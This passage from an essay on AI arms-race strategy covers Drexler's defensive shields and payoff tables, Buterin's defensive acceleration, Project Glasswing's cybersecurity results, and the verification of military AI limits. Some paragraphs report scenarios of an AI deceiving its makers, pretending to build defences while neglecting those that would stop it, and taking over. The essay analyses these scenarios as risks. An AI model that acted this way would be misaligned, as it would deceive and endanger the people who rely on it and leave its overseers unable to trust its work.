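In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with him about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States couldn't slow down for long enough without losing its lead. The same objection applies to Drexler's leading force, whose lead had to last until the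 safeguards were ready.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. To do that safely, it would need to know how close China was. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

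## Strategies of shared defence and verification

A state has less reason to race, threaten or seek promises if it can defend itself well against whoever is ahead. Drexler hoped AI would give foresighted defenders this ability. That depends on building the defences in time and convincing rivals that they are purely defensive.

### Active shields

Drexler modelled his active shields on the immune system. In 1986 he worried about tiny machines that copy themselves, and he thought no fixed wall could keep out every kind that someone might design. He expected engineers to build machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells do with invaders.

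The shields would have to stop threats that nobody had seen yet, so he proposed inventing such threats in sealed laboratories first. Engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design programs would compete there, some building weapons and others building defences, much as EURISKO had tested new fleets against its earlier ones. Promising shields would then go through further tests in space before anyone relied on them.

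He pointed out that after a billion years of competition, cells still defend themselves against viruses. He admitted that they often fail, which weakens the comparison. A species can survive infections that kill one in a hundred of its members, but a single failure to stop a replicator that spreads everywhere could wipe it out. He also argued that with the million-fold speed-up he imagined for AI, one year's work would put a million years of progress into the shield.

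Even so, he didn't claim that a shield could withstand another great power. He thought nobody could predict an open-ended arms race between two states with assemblers. He assumed that the leading force would already have won the race and kept its rivals from catching up, so the shield would face only what people could build in secret.

Drexler also described a missile shield between equal powers that might not need assemblers. Satellites would fire automatically, and only at mass launches of missiles, whoever launched them. No general would command the satellites from day to day, so they would hinder both sides. Other countries could inspect the main designs and production steps.

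A shield that also stops its owner's missiles partly answers the worry that having a shield makes it safer to attack. If it ignored launches of fewer than 100 missiles, for example, it would block a first strike of 1,000 but let through a retaliation of 20. However, an attacker could spread out its launches or use bombers. Whoever maintains the shield's satellites could also change their software, and a factory inspection would not reveal a later update.

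### The alternatives Drexler rejected

In the chapter "Strategies and Survival", Drexler arrived at shields by ruling out other plans. If the democracies alone banned the research, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no clear place to draw the line, since ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, and a hidden laboratory might be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering states with nuclear weapons. An all-out effort by the democracies might provoke the Soviet Union to attack while it still could. He also doubted that a balance of power would last, because with technology this fast "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

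He gave more thought to developing the technology jointly. Checking an arms-control agreement on AI would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which he considered as close a relationship as full cooperation. But joint development would give both sides the same weapons without protecting either, because whichever side struck first could still win.

Drexler recommended that the democracies keep their lead, build shields as openly as they could, and invite the Soviet Union to take part. He thought the invitation would be somewhat reassuring even if it was refused. Under this plan, the Soviet leaders would still have had to accept being behind for good, and Drexler conceded that it is hard to look harmless from a position of strength.

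### Planning now and switching later

Drexler's recent essays no longer depend on one side staying ahead, mainly because no government can know it will win. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argues that a better algorithm may make up for a rival's lack of chips, and that the rival may have made discoveries in secret or stolen them. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it came to light in 2023. Weapons also surprise the armies that use them, as tanks did in the First World War and small drones have done recently.

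He thinks this uncertainty is useful because a state that was sure it was losing might attack. It could explode nuclear weapons high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected data centres for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that its rival would only retaliate in kind.

Drexler is right that nobody can be certain of winning, but uncertainty doesn't make the odds equal. The United States has so much more compute than China that an American president might reasonably think its chances are good.

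His second reason is abundance. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that if AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, a larger share is worth less than it seems. He assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. A state with half the world's resources today could cooperate and keep half after the growth, which would make it 1,000 times richer, or gamble on getting 90 per cent, which would make it 1,800 times richer. On Drexler's natural logarithm scale, these gains are worth 6.9 and 7.5. If losing would leave the state at today's level, it should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 92 per cent. If it valued every extra unit of wealth equally, the threshold would be 56 per cent.

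The argument from abundance works better for living standards than for armies. A state with 90 per cent of the world's resources can outspend all the others combined nine to one, however rich they all are. Drexler accepts that abundance removes a motive for conquest but does not make anyone safe. For safety, he relies on his plan for states to deploy defences together and check on each other.

Of the necessary abilities, he expects provably secure software to arrive first, and the AI-assisted proofs described earlier are a step towards it. Structured transparency, his term for letting an inspector learn specific facts while other secrets stay hidden, would come next. Very large manufacturing capacity would follow, and the mass deployment of verified defences would come last because it depends on all the others.

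That order is a problem for his plan because the factories that could build the defences could build attacking weapons just as quickly. States would have to get through a period when such weapons could be mass-produced but the shared defence was not yet ready.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes preparing early. Governments would keep competing for now, while analysts worked out how shared defences could operate and experts from rival countries met informally. Leaders would then have a finished plan when the dangers of the race became too great to ignore. The new system would need weapons and inspectors, so arms makers and intelligence agencies would keep their work and should oppose the change less. He thinks the change could take years, or perhaps only months.

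The preparation takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to trust a rival yet. Timing the switch is harder, because Drexler wants it to come "late in the game, but before a crisis". If a government waits for clear evidence of danger, one side may already be far ahead, and that side will then have less reason to share.

### The payoff table

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler assigns numbers to the results of cooperating on defence and of seeking dominance. Each pair lists state A's result first, then state B's.

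| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The numbers alone don't support his claim that well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A loses 100 by cooperating but averages zero in an evenly matched race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 95 from mutual cooperation to a race.

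The states can escape this dilemma if defences and inspections are good enough to make a one-sided bid for dominance fail. No state can then get the payoff of 100 by exploiting a partner that cooperates, so each must choose between 95 from cooperating and a gamble that averages zero.

If governments think such defences are impossible, they won't seriously consider cooperating. They will race, because neither side will accept a payoff of −100. Drexler believes this is the prevailing view today. He finds it strange that people who expect superintelligence to do almost anything assume it can't provide these defences. But he makes the opposite assumption when he writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything". Fearon complains that people give AI whatever abilities their argument requires, and his complaint applies to both Drexler and the people he criticises.

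A state confident of winning may also refuse to cooperate. If its chance of winning is *p*, a race is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than the 95 it would get from cooperating only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth −100 to each side, even a state sure to beat its rival can expect only 90, less than it would get from cooperating. Drexler also notes that a rival that saw this confidence might strike first.

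The result depends heavily on how much a state values victory. Drexler's figure of 100 covers only material welfare, and he admits that it may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. If victory is worth *V*, a state prefers racing when its chance of winning is above 195/(*V* + 100).

| Value of victory | Chance of winning at which racing becomes the better choice |
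|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5% |
| 150 | 78% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 300 | 49% |

A government that values victory at 300 would choose an even race over cooperation. Telling it about future abundance would not change its choice, because it wants something other than wealth.

The essay's title refers to pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Drexler follows Schelling in preferring warnings to threats, because a state may not want to carry out a punishment it has threatened, while a warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the danger of an unrestrained race. If the rival understands the offer and still refuses, Drexler would take this as a sign of possible hostility and a natural reason to arm. This inference is risky, since a government may refuse because it doubts the shield would work or thinks the inspectors would be spies, and outsiders can't easily tell these doubts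 from aggression.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to start building protections now instead of waiting for governments to change course. He calls this approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration. In July 2025 he applied it to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's AI deceives its makers and later kills most of humanity with a biological weapon. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, quotes and answers him in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

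Buterin would rather protect people from attacks ("armor the sheep") than find and stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). A powerful AI could do great harm if it took over a system that watches everybody to catch attackers, but it couldn't use an air filter against the people who breathe through it. He also wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, as it does in the scenario, the second-strongest AI could put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then.

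Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all day. His main objection is that the defences may come too late. He thinks that when AI is improving very fast, a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. There may also be no friendly AI nearly as capable as the most advanced AI. People would then be asking the AI they need protection from to build the defences, and it could pretend to work on many projects while neglecting those that would stop it.

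Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that a takeover and building physical defences would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. He also suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant, because even a trustworthy AI might have different priorities from theirs.

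Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects defences to keep pace by themselves, but not of a deliberate effort to build them early. Kokotajlo accepts that there will be more time for this if AI progresses more slowly than in his scenario. Air filters are a good place to start because they need no advanced AI and would also help against ordinary epidemics.

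### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview meant to give software defenders a head start. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and from fields such as power, water and health care.

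Among the partners, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had told the software's maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can change its own code without waiting for an outside volunteer.

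Outsiders have questioned the results. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data", which Anthropic would not release in detail (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity 2026) compared Anthropic's own records nearly five months after the launch. The company reported 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 2,736. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while the company's dashboard showed 421 fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

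Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his count. Even by the higher figure, fewer than 2 per cent of the findings had led to a repair. Most of the rest had not reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. These counts leave out whatever the partners fixed in their own products, so they understate what the project achieved.

The length of the defenders' head start depends on what one counts as ending it. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This did not give attackers the model's full ability, because it blocks some dangerous requests and passes high-risk ones to the weaker Opus 4.8 (ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*). The head start shrank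 further when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, about five months after Mythos. Such gaps were wider through most of 2025, when leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

A five-month head start is short for the software industry, which normally allows 90 days between finding a flaw and making it public. If a repair takes the full 90 days, only flaws found in the first two months are fixed before the head start ends, and users still have to install the fix. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it is no longer worth arguing over who should have access. He is right that access limits can't hold for long, but Mozilla made good use of a few months. The delay helps much less when maintainers have no time to repair their software.

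### Why limits on AI are hard to check

A state can repair its own software without alarming anyone or asking a rival's permission, but limits on military AI require each side to know that the other is keeping them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is difficult in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout both the economy and the armed forces.

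Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it is separate from most other activities. Inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how an army uses it, which could reveal military weaknesses and business secrets. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may therefore reveal more than a state will accept.

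AI may also make other weapons harder to identify. An army could fit missile launchers to a crewless cargo ship that looks like any other, since it would not need the cabins that a warship's crew requires. A software change could let a network of farm drones scout for an army.

Drexler's table gives a rough idea of how good the inspections must be. Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement wins 100 if nobody notices in time, and otherwise ends up in an even race worth zero on average. Honest cooperation is worth 95, so even a 6 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating worth less than cooperating. But a state that values victory at 200 would expect 50 from an even race. If cooperation is still worth 95 to it, inspectors would have to catch it more than 70 per cent of the time. Weak inspections may therefore restrain a state that mainly wants to be rich and safe, but not one that badly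 wants to win.

Drexler hopes that structured transparency will make inspection less revealing. For example, an inspector's program might examine a model inside a sealed computer and report only whether it contained a banned function. A mathematical proof about the program could help assure the inspected state that it wasn't copying anything else. The inspector would also need to know that the army really used this model, which no proof about the program can show.

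Large data centres are easier to check, since observers can use satellite images to estimate how much computing they can do. An agreement could limit the size of these sites, but this would restrict computing for medicine and business as well as for weapons, and it would not show what the permitted computers were doing.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe would keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones instead of trying to limit AI itself. They argue that technology alone doesn't determine how easily the two can be told apart. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Anyone could then tell them apart, although nobody had planned this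 for arms control.

Governments could deliberately make military AI easier to identify and inspect. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can audit. A small group of leading states and companies would set these rules, check one another, and supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted them. Vaynman and Volpe call this group an AI cartel and compare it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and put stricter conditions on outsiders. They doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, or even together with China, because too many other states and companies matter.

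Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Retailers often insist on wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, and buyers pay more for it. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which regulates the diamond trade, governments provide customs checks that no company could carry out alone. AI companies that want military contracts would have similar incentives to join. Companies that give their models away would have less incentive, and anyone who downloads a model could try to remove the watermark.

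A watermark also identifies only the systems that a state declares. An army that wants to cheat can leave it off, and an unmarked system might be civilian or secretly military. The rules would still help if they made cheating harder. Vaynman and Volpe point to Iran, which found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But armies are moving towards using the same models as civilians. In the war with Iran, the American military searched for targets with Claude, which civilians use for office work. Separate military models would cost more and might fall behind the commercial ones.

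If the cartel worked, it would let rivals see more of what they face and perhaps agree on narrower limits later, but it would not itself reduce the number or power of anyone's weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe also set three conditions for their plan: cheating must not bring an advantage that is large or that a state can hide for long, inspections must not expose important company secrets, and the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the major powers to reach each stage of AI at nearly the same time. If Drexler's third premise is true and a lead can suddenly become decisive, the temptation to cheat would probably be too strong for any agreement. So the best time to negotiate one is while the leading countries' models are still only months apart.
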